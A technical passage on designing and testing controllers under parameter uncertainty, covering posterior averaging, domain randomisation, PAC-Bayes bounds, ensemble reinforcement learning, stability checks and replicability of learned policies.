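The worst-case design found no controller in 46 per cent of the trials with 12 state variables. The averaging method always found one, using only 100 posterior draws for a system with 288 unknown parameters. With very little data, the averaging method also stabilised the true three-variable system in most trials, while the worst-case methods usually failed to find a stabilising controller.

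They also balanced a real inverted pendulum, and their method worked with less data than the worst-case methods needed. But the controller based on the best estimate also did well, so the experiment is weak evidence for averaging.

### Domain randomisation

Robotics researchers use a similar method called domain randomisation, which trains one controller on many simulators with different parameters and minimises the average cost. Fujinami and colleagues analysed it for linear systems with quadratic costs, assuming that the model has the right form and that the controller observes the whole state. If the simulators' parameters are drawn uniformly from a confidence region around the estimate, the excess cost over the optimum falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of experiments. For large N, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, and a controller designed from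 the best estimate alone does equally well.

Domain randomisation is expected to have an advantage at small N, where the theoretical results are of little use. The proof requires more data for domain randomisation than for the best estimate, because it can't rule out a controller that does well on most of the region but very badly near the true parameters. In simulations of the same three-variable system with 500 random seeds, domain randomisation stabilised the system with fewer experiments than the best estimate.

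Their training algorithm leaves out any draw that the current gain doesn't stabilise, because the cost of such a draw is infinite. These draws therefore have no influence on the next update, and nothing guarantees that the final gain will stabilise them.

Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization*, avoid this by starting from a gain that stabilises all the draws. They prove that gradient steps then reach the best gain for those draws if the starting cost is at most eight times the lowest possible cost and the systems are similar enough. For the system with b = 0.8 or 1.2, the similarity condition would require the two values of b to differ by no more than about 0.000000015, although a difference of 0.4 causes no trouble in the calculation above. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so gradient steps may still reach the best gain when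 it fails.

The procedure for finding the starting gain begins with heavily discounted costs, which are finite even for a controller that does nothing, and raises the discount factor step by step. In the example with a = 1.2, doing nothing has a finite cost for any discount factor below 0.69. The procedure can succeed only if a single gain stabilises every draw, which rules out the case with the unknown sign.

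*Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie, 2026) replaces gradient steps with a form of Q-value averaging. Each round computes the value of the current gain under every draw, then finds the gain that would be best if those values stayed fixed, giving more weight to draws under which the state varies more. The algorithm then moves part of the way to that gain. Because all the draws share one gain, the values are computed without assuming that the controller will learn the parameters. Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie prove that a small enough step always keeps every sampled system stable and, under a smoothness condition, lowers the average cost. Convergence to the best gain needs a further assumption about the shape of the cost.

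Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie tested the algorithm on 50 simulated inverted pendulums whose mass and length varied by up to 25 per cent. To hold a pendulum upright, the controller's torque per unit of angle has to exceed gravity times mass times length, which in their units is 10 for the standard pendulum and 15.6 for the heaviest and longest one. A controller with a value of 12 would balance the standard pendulum but let the heaviest and longest one fall. The new algorithm took a more direct path to the best gain than gradient steps did from one starting point, but a less direct path at first from another. They didn't try the final gain on pendulums outside the 50, so the stability guarantee covers only those.

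### A cost guarantee without stability

*A PAC-Bayes Approach for Controlling Unknown Linear Discrete-time Systems* (Luo, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gives a different kind of guarantee, an upper limit on expected cost that holds with a chosen probability. The method learns a probability distribution over controllers for systems that vary from one unit to the next, such as machines from one factory, by running each candidate controller on sampled systems. The limit, called a PAC-Bayes bound, is the average cost in the training runs plus two terms, one for how far the learned distribution has moved from the initial one and one for how much the costs can vary. The "posterior" here is the distribution over controllers, so it doesn't describe uncertainty about the system's parameters.

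The bound assumes known limits on the entries of A and B and noise without heavy tails. It covers a fixed number of steps, 20 in the first experiment, and does not require the system to be stable. In the unknown-sign example, the fixed gain with the lowest expected cost over 20 steps is zero. The system diverges under both signs with that gain, but a correct bound on the 20-step cost would still be finite. The proof also uses the largest possible entry of a matrix as a limit on how much the matrix can scale the state. This is wrong for more than one state variable, since a 2-by-2 matrix with every entry equal to 0.3 can scale the state by 0.6. The constants need correcting before anyone relies on the bound.

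In the first experiment, the cost stayed below the bound for every amount of training data, but the entries of A were at most 0.3 in size, so all the systems were stable without control. In a second experiment, on one fixed system with larger entries, the learned controllers came very close to the optimal cost, while the cost of the initial distribution became several orders of magnitude higher as the number of steps grew. This shows that the method can find good controllers among 25 candidates, but not that its bound would exclude unstable ones.

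### HypEMBER: an ensemble without a stability proof

Most reinforcement-learning controllers for nonlinear systems have no stability guarantee, and their builders rely on tests. In *HypEMBER*, Botteghi, Fasel and colleagues (2026) trained an ensemble of five policies and five Q-networks on systems whose physical parameters change between episodes. Auxiliary networks generate the weights of the policies and Q-networks from the current state and parameters. All members of the ensemble learn from the same stored experience, so the Q-networks don't correspond to separate posterior draws.

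The first test system was the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which models flame fronts and thin films and behaves chaotically without control. The controller had to bring the system to rest using eight sensors and eight actuators. In the second system, the controller had to steer a particle through two swirling currents to a target. Botteghi and colleagues trained every controller without noise, then added random errors of 0 to 40 per cent to the sensor readings, the physical parameters or both. They call the parameter errors misspecification, although the equations still had the right form.

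All the controllers lost reward as the errors grew, usually with a large drop when errors were between 10 and 30 per cent. HypEMBER and SUNRISE, an earlier ensemble method, performed best with large errors. HypeRL, which uses the same kind of auxiliary networks without an ensemble of policies, was often as good or better at errors up to 10 per cent. HypEMBER and HypeRL also use different training algorithms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ensemble.

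The single episodes that Botteghi and colleagues report in detail show how far the reward can fall. These are total rewards, where values closer to zero are better:

| System and errors | HypEMBER | SUNRISE | HypeRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flame-front equation, no errors | −53.6 | −59.4 | −52.6 |
| Flame-front equation, sensor and parameter errors | −76.7 | −84.7 | −89.1 |
| Particle, no errors | −9.8 | −8.8 | −44.7 |
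| Particle, 40% parameter errors | −9.1 | −8.3 | −155.2 |
| Particle, 40% sensor errors | −315.9 | −629.8 | −376.6 |

HypEMBER had the best reward in the particle task with sensor errors, but it still lost control of the particle. Its total reward of −315.9 over at most 800 steps means that the particle was typically about 0.9 from the target, farther than its starting distance of 0.66. A ranking by reward doesn't show this failure.

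Combining an ensemble's policies can also cause instability. By default, HypEMBER applies the mean of the five policies' actions. Suppose one policy for a linear system turns the state (x₁, x₂) into (4x₂, 0) and another turns it into (0, 4x₁). Each brings the state to zero within two steps, but the mean of their actions produces (2x₂, 2x₁), which doubles the size of the state at every step. HypEMBER can instead use a cautious rule, the mean Q-value minus a multiple of the standard deviation. This helped with sensor errors, but not with parameter errors alone in the flame-front task. Neither rule includes a check that the resulting system is stable.

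### Counting the draws that diverge

A builder can run that check on any final controller by testing it under every posterior draw and reporting the share of draws for which the system diverges. For a linear system with a fixed gain, this takes one eigenvalue calculation per draw. In the examples above, the share is 100 per cent when the sign is unknown and zero when b is 0.8 or 1.2.

For a nonlinear system, the builder has to simulate each draw from several starting states and count the runs that leave a set range. The runs need to be long, because a deviation that grows by 0.76 per cent per step takes about 300 steps to grow tenfold. The simulation should also include everything the deployed controller does, such as updating its posterior, because a controller that learns can stabilise systems that no fixed gain can.

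The stability check should use new draws. If none of the 25 training draws diverges, the share of the whole posterior that diverges could still be as high as about 12 per cent. If none of 5,000 new draws diverges, that share is probably below 0.06 per cent.

A high share of diverging draws doesn't prove that the controller will fail on the real system. In the tests by Umenberger and Schön, the controller that was optimal for the true system failed on 61.6 per cent of the draws with three state variables and on all of them with twelve. Those problems penalised control heavily, so the optimal controller reduced the deviation by only 3 or 4 per cent per step, and small changes to the model were enough to make the controlled system unstable. But the builder doesn't know which draw is closest to the truth, and should find out what the diverging draws have in common. If they share an unusual value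 of one parameter, measuring that parameter may show whether the real system would diverge too. If they need the opposite action from the others, as with the unknown sign, the controller has to probe the system before it commits to a gain.

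## Testing whether decisions repeat and whether they are right

Even if a controller keeps the system from diverging, its choices may depend on chance in the training, the posterior draws or the data. A builder can find out which by repeating the procedure with one of these varied, then two, then all three.

### Four reruns in order

1. Keep the data and the posterior draws, and train again with a new learning seed. If the chosen action changes, training is the cause.
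2. Keep the data, but take new draws as well as a new seed. Any additional changes come from the draws.
3. Take a new data set, compute its posterior and repeat the whole procedure. Any additional changes come from the data.
4. Test the finished controller in a simulator with a different structure. A large loss there points to misspecification.

The order of the reruns matters because each one includes the noise from the earlier ones. If changing only the seed changes the action in a third of the states, the builder should fix the training before testing anything else.

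A second real record rarely exists, so the builder has to simulate one. They pick a parameter set from the posterior, treat it as the truth and generate a record as long as the real one, with the same actions and measurement noise. The controller learns only from this record, but the builder knows the true parameters and can check whether the decisions are right.

The production line shows what the new record adds. Suppose the true wear rate is 0.30, so running slow is right, but the factory's record happens to contain only 4 wear events in 20 fast runs. With fully converged tables, reruns would give these results:

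| What changes between runs | Agreement rate | Runs that choose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Learning seed only | 100% | All or none |
| Seed and 25 draws | 76% | 14% |
| Seed and 1,000 draws | 100% | 0% |
| Seed, 1,000 draws and a new 20-run record | 64% | 76% |

On the factory's own record, the controller with 1,000 draws makes the same wrong decision every time, so agreement alone doesn't reveal the error. On simulated records, it chooses wrongly 24 per cent of the time with 20 runs and about 5 per cent with 200. Since the factory doesn't know the true rate, it should repeat the test for several plausible rates. At a rate of 0.20, where running fast is right, the controller chooses correctly only 63 per cent of the time.

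Simulated records share the simulator's structure, so testing on them can't reveal a missing mechanism. Suppose the probability of wear is 0.10 on cool steps and 0.50 on hot ones, and both are equally common. A simulator without temperature, fitted to a long record, estimates the average of 0.30, and every rerun chooses to run slow, for a return of 40. A controller that runs fast on cool steps and slow on hot ones would earn 42.9. The builder can discover this 7 per cent loss only by testing in a simulator that includes temperature. The epidemic controller was tested only on epidemics from the planner's own model, so a useful alternative would have separate age groups or a much lower rate of admission to intensive care.

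### Splitting the variation

Returns vary even between tests of one unchanged controller, because each test contains random events. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) separates this variation from differences between training seeds, for a low-cost robot arm that learns from human demonstrations. With the learning method ACT, the four seeds at each amount of data differed no more than chance would explain. With SmolVLA, the seeds did differ in whether the arm started moving. A third method had only two seeds per amount of data, too few to tell whether its dip at 100 demonstrations was real.

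A builder should test each controller several times before comparing seeds. A controller that succeeds 80 per cent of the time will score between about 60 and 100 per cent in most tests of 20 attempts, so scores of 70 and 90 per cent for two seeds do not show that the seeds differ.

Decisions depend on the difference in averaged Q-value between the two leading actions in a given state, so this is the quantity whose variance should be split. The paired-run estimate described earlier, half the average squared difference between runs, applies at every level of rerun. Suppose it is 1 for runs that share their draws, 4 for runs with new draws and 13 for runs with new records. Learning then accounts for 1, the draws for 3 and the data for 9. Using four times as many draws would cut the learning part to 0.25 and the draw part to 0.75. The total would fall to 10, which lowers the standard deviation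 only from 3.6 to 3.2, so collecting more data would help more.

Ten simulated records, with two sets of draws for each record and two trainings for each set, make 40 runs, enough to roughly separate the effects of the records, the draws and the training. The loss under a different model structure shouldn't be added to these effects, because a few alternative simulators chosen by hand aren't a random sample. The builder should report the return under each one separately.

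### Measuring agreement

The agreement rate depends on the states in which the builder compares decisions. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses the states that the trained policies visit, averaged over runs. This leaves out states that never arise, but two algorithms may be tested on different states. To compare controllers, the builder should pool the states that the controllers visit and use that same set for every test.

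Comparing whole tables can inflate the agreement rate. Training never updates about 50 of the epidemic controller's 200 rows, so two runs with the same starting table always agree on those rows. If they agree on 80 per cent of the other 150, the rate over the whole table is 85 per cent.

Ten runs give 45 pairs to compare. If eight runs choose a semi-lockdown in some state and two choose mild closures, 28 + 1 = 29 of the 45 pairs agree, or 64 per cent. Reporting the average loss from disagreements next to this rate helps, because switching between two actions with nearly equal values causes little loss.

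Two runs that agree on most decisions can still produce different plans. If they have a 95 per cent chance of agreeing on each decision, independently of the others, they match on all 30 decisions of the epidemic plan only 21 per cent of the time. With 99 per cent agreement per decision, they match 74 per cent of the time. To match 95 per cent of the time, they need about 99.8 per cent agreement per decision.

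This calculation ignores feedback. Once two runs impose different restrictions, their bed counts also differ, so the right action may differ between them. The builder should therefore give every run the same histories of bed counts and past restrictions, and separately measure how soon two runs diverge when each follows its own decisions.

The agreement rate also needs a measure of quality beside it, because a controller that always orders a full lockdown agrees with itself perfectly.

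### Spread, worst runs and shortfall

*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) set out two kinds of measure that researchers still use. Dispersion is the width of the distribution of results, measured for example by the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles). Risk is how bad the worst results are, measured by the conditional value at risk (the average of the worst few per cent). The two complement each other because the interquartile range ignores the tails.

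The interquartile mean averages the middle half of the runs, so it ignores rare failures. Suppose eight runs return −200, 70, 72, 74, 75, 76, 78 and 80. The ordinary mean is about 41, but the interquartile mean is about 74. The interquartile mean describes a typical run better, but it hides that one training run in eight failed.

In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues proposed comparing algorithms by the interquartile mean, with bootstrap intervals. These intervals are computed by resampling the runs with replacement many times and recording how much the summary statistic changes. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, several widely cited improvements on an Atari benchmark disappeared or reversed under this analysis. More recent work often uses more runs. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains 30 seeds for each combination of method and environment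 and reports the median and interquartile range.

Comparing the spread of returns takes more runs than many studies have. The table shows how large the ratio of two observed standard deviations must be to be significant at the 5 per cent level, assuming normally distributed returns.

| Runs per controller | Ratio needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 1.45 |

Even if the true ratio equals the one in the table, the test misses the difference about half the time. Iannucci and colleagues report that total reward varied less with Q-learning than with the threshold rule across ten simulated epidemics. With ten replicates per method, this difference would be hard to distinguish from chance unless the threshold rule's standard deviation was at least twice that of Q-learning.

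Bad results can come from a bad controller or from bad luck with a good one. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) therefore measures the spread between training runs separately from the worst results of one fixed controller over many tests. Testing before deployment lets a builder discard a controller from a failed training run, but it can't rule out an unlucky epidemic. Testing a fixed controller takes little compute, so the builder can run thousands of tests and average the worst 1 per cent of results.

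Summary scores should also be accompanied by measures in the units of the problem. *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared epidemic controllers and found that their average rewards were too close to tell them apart. Its ranking by epidemic-specific measures largely matched a ranking that also included dispersion and risk. For intensive care, such measures could be the peak number of occupied beds and the number of days above capacity.

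None of these measures shows whether a better decision was available. To find out, the builder trains a reference controller on the true parameters of each simulated test and subtracts the tested controller's return from the reference's. On the production line with a wear rate of 0.30, the reference runs the line slowly and earns 40, while a controller that runs it fast earns 38.4, a shortfall of 1.6. A controller without the true parameters usually can't bring the average shortfall to zero, so the number is most useful for comparing controllers on the same tests. A negative average shortfall over many tests means the reference needs more training.

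The reference must also receive more information than the tested controller when the state is uncertain. A reference that is given the transmission rates but otherwise only the bed count makes the same errors in distinguishing rising from falling epidemics, so the shortfall doesn't reflect them.

### Comparisons that isolate averaging

Good agreement and a small shortfall don't prove that averaging produced them. Four comparisons can show this:

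| Alternative | What a comparison with the averaged controller measures |
|---|---|
| One posterior draw (K = 1) | The benefit of using more than one draw |
| One table at the posterior mean | The benefit of representing uncertainty at all |
| One table trained on all draws, with a new draw for each simulated run | The cost of assuming that the parameters will soon be known |
| Any of these with the same total number of updates | The part of the gain that comes from extra training |

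The table trained on all draws can produce better decisions than the averaged tables. In the delivery robot example, it gives each direction in the corridor its correct value of 0, because the robot trains there under both draws. The robot reaches the state "the sign showed left" only when left is correct, so it learns that going left from there earns 10. It therefore reads the sign and earns 9, while a robot using the averaged tables commits to a direction and earns 0. This works only if the state records what the sign showed and the draw stays fixed within each run.

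In the epidemic study, Iannucci and colleagues gave the Q-learning controller and the threshold rule the same computing time, so the comparison was fair, but it didn't test averaging.

The builder should test all controllers on the same epidemics, because this makes the measured differences between them less noisy. If two controllers are equally good, one or the other still wins at least eight of ten tests 11 per cent of the time, and at least nine of ten 2 per cent of the time. Ten epidemics with one trained controller test only one training run, so the builder also has to train each alternative several times.

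### What replicability theory promises

Theorists study how much data an algorithm needs to return the same policy twice. Under the strict requirement of Eaton and colleagues, an algorithm is ρ-replicable if, with probability at least 1 − ρ, it returns an identical policy when rerun on fresh data with the same internal random numbers. This is the new-record test from the list above, with the learning seed held fixed.

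The algorithm in *From Generative to Episodic* needs about S²A/(ρ²ε²) samples, times factors that depend on the length of an episode, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, ρ the permitted disagreement and ε the permitted loss of return. Reducing ρ from 10 to 1 per cent therefore takes 100 times as much data. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a number of samples proportional to SA, so with 100 states, replicability requires about 100 times as many samples even before the factor of 1/ρ².

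Some of this sample requirement is unavoidable. *Replicability in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derived a minimum sample count that grows with 1/ρ², but according to *From Generative to Episodic*, the earlier proofs relied on an unproven conjecture. The newer paper proves, without that conjecture, that a learner that has to explore for itself needs at least about S²/(ρ²ε²) samples. Its most data-efficient algorithm takes too much computation to be practical, and the computationally efficient version needs about S³A/(ρ²ε²) samples.

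These samples come from the real system. A simulator can easily produce millions more, but those remove only the noise from training and from the draws. A builder with a short record should therefore expect some decisions to differ between data sets. The guarantee that the policy is nearly optimal applies only to the system that produced the samples, so it may not hold for the real system if the simulator is wrong.

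A weaker goal is list replicability, where reruns may return different policies, but all must come from a short list. For a problem with S states, A actions and H steps, Zhang and colleagues prove that with their random tolerance, a learner that can directly sample every state returns one of at most SAH + 1 policies with high probability. For 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, that is 4,001 policies out of 4¹⁰⁰⁰ possible ones. They also show that when the accuracy requirement is very strict, no algorithm can guarantee a list of fewer than 400 policies for a problem of this size.

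In experiments on three simple control problems, with 25 runs per setting, larger tolerances made performance more stable but worse. On the Atari game NameThisGame, however, adding the tolerance to a strong agent improved its score substantially.

For a controller that learns while it operates, it may also matter that every intermediate decision repeats. *Replicable Constrained Bandits* (2026) requires two runs to follow the same sequence of strategies, the formal counterpart of matching on all 30 epidemic decisions. Zhang and colleagues also give a list version of this requirement, but the bound on the list's size grows to about S³AH³, or 4 billion in the example above.

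### Policies that change with every update

Neural networks add variation that a comparison of seeds can miss. Schaul and colleagues found that a single update changed a deep Q-network's preferred action in about 10 per cent of states in a typical run. At that rate, if decisions were independent, two copies of a network saved one update apart would agree on all 30 decisions in a sequence only about 4 per cent of the time.

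The builder can measure this churn by saving the network after each of the last ten updates and computing the agreement rate between consecutive copies. If that rate is about as low as the rate between seeds, when training stops matters as much as the seed. Averaging the Q-values of the last few copies reduces this variation.

Schaul and colleagues found that churn drives much of a network's exploration, enough that agents can do without deliberately random actions, and that reducing churn during training can lower performance. But *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how changes in the values and the policy cause further changes in each other and can make learning unstable, and it adds a component that limits both. Which effect dominates probably depends on the algorithm, so the builder should check the return as well as the agreement rate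 after any attempt to reduce churn.

*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents QED, a method meant to make separate training runs behave alike. Its policies sample actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/α), so a higher temperature α makes the probabilities more even. QED trains two Q-networks in each run and raises the temperature in states where they disagree. It assumes that two networks in the same run disagree about as much as networks from different runs would.

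Suppose one run values two actions at 10 and 9, and another run values them at 9 and 10. If each run takes the action with the highest value, their choices always differ. With softmax sampling at a temperature of 2, the first run picks the first action 62 per cent of the time and the second run picks it 38 per cent of the time. The two policies are now similar, but they choose the same action only 47 per cent of the time because each chooses almost at random. A builder who needs identical decisions should measure directly how often the decisions match.

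On 18 simulated control tasks with ten seeds each, QED reduced the difference between the runs' policies about a hundredfold. The strongest setting lowered the return by about 5 per cent with one base algorithm and by more than 10 per cent with the other. The spread of returns fell by up to half with the first algorithm. It did not fall with the second, even though the policies had become more similar, and single runs sometimes failed to learn.

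### An ensemble controller judged on few seeds

*Disentangling aleatoric and epistemic risks in bus fleet control* (Zhang and Zheng, 2026) illustrates how conclusions can change when researchers add seeds and comparisons. Its controller, RE-SAC, decides how long to hold buses at stops on a simulated 22-stop line to keep them from bunching. RE-SAC extends soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that trains a policy alongside its Q-networks, with an ensemble of K Q-networks and penalties for uncertainty.

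The first version of the paper concluded that RE-SAC had the highest and most stable reward because it separated random noise in traffic from lack of data. For the revision, Zhang and Zheng added two training seeds to the original one. These are the rewards in thousands, with standard deviations between seeds in brackets:

| Controller | End of training, three seeds | Separate tests, two new seeds |
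|---|---|---|
| SAC | −504 (30) | −482 (28) |
| RE-SAC, K = 2 | −592 (176) | −443 (10) |
| RE-SAC, K = 5 | −569 (217) | −557 (117) |
| RE-SAC, K = 10 | −435 (16) | −446 (2) |
| RE-SAC, K = 20 | −434 (42) | −441 (26) |
| RE-SAC, K = 40 | −458 (15) | −496 (15) |

At the end of training, ensembles of 10 or 20 networks did best, but in the tests on the two new seeds an ensemble of two (K = 2) did equally well. Either the original seed was unlucky for K = 2, or reward during training is a poor guide to reward in tests. With three seeds, the thirteenfold difference in spread between K = 5 and K = 10 is larger than chance would usually produce, but the difference between K = 10 and K = 20 isn't. The standard deviation of 2 is also almost no evidence of stability, because it comes from only two seeds.

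SAC normally computes its learning target from the lowest of its value estimates, which makes the values too low in a noisy system. In matched comparisons with ten networks, replacing the minimum with the mean raised the return and reduced this error in all three seeds. The full method did worse in every seed than the same method without its penalty on the size of the network weights. Even if a change had no effect, the results would go the same way in all three seeds a quarter of the time, so each comparison needs more runs. Zhang and Zheng now conclude that their evidence supports the explanation about the minimum but doesn't show that the method separates the two kinds of uncertainty.

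The comparison also included a simple rule that needs no training. It holds a bus for half the difference between the gap behind it and the gap ahead, up to 60 seconds. In one test, the rule scored −437, about the same as the best ensembles, while running buses without holding scored −841. A builder should include a rule like this in every comparison, because agreement between seeds and a win over another learning algorithm don't show that learning was worth the effort.

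### From symptom to remedy

The table lists the likely causes of common test results. Some results have more than one possible cause, so the builder should confirm the cause before changing the controller.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The action changes with a new learning seed, although the draws are the same | Unfinished training, or churn in a neural network | Train longer, check the learning rate, average several trainings per draw or the last saved copies |
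| The action changes with new draws | Too few draws, or a near-tie | Add draws; in a near-tie, keep the current action or return both |
| The action changes with a new record, however many draws there are | The data don't settle the question | Collect data on the parameter that separates the actions |
| Reruns agree almost perfectly with very few draws | Duplicate or overconfident draws, or one action that wins under every draw | Count distinct draws, run a posterior predictive check and compare with the reference controller |
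| Reruns agree, but the shortfall is large | A misleading record, an incomplete state, or the assumption that the parameters will soon be known | Test on new records, add recent observations to the state, train one policy for all draws |
| The averaged Q-value is far above the simulated return | The same assumption about future knowledge, or the upward bias of Q-learning | Compute the value of perfect information along the path; train longer or use double Q-learning |
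| Most runs do well, but a few do very badly | A rare catastrophic parameter set, or a failed training run | Retrain the bad draw with another seed; if the loss remains, sample that region deliberately and weight it correctly |
| The return is good, but the state drifts further from its target | Closed-loop instability that short simulations or discounting hide | Simulate for longer, count the draws that diverge, require stability in the design |
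| The controller does well in its own simulator and badly in another | Misspecification | Add the missing mechanism, or draw from several models |
| One draw or the posterior mean does equally well with the same number of updates | Averaging adds little in this problem | Use the simpler controller |
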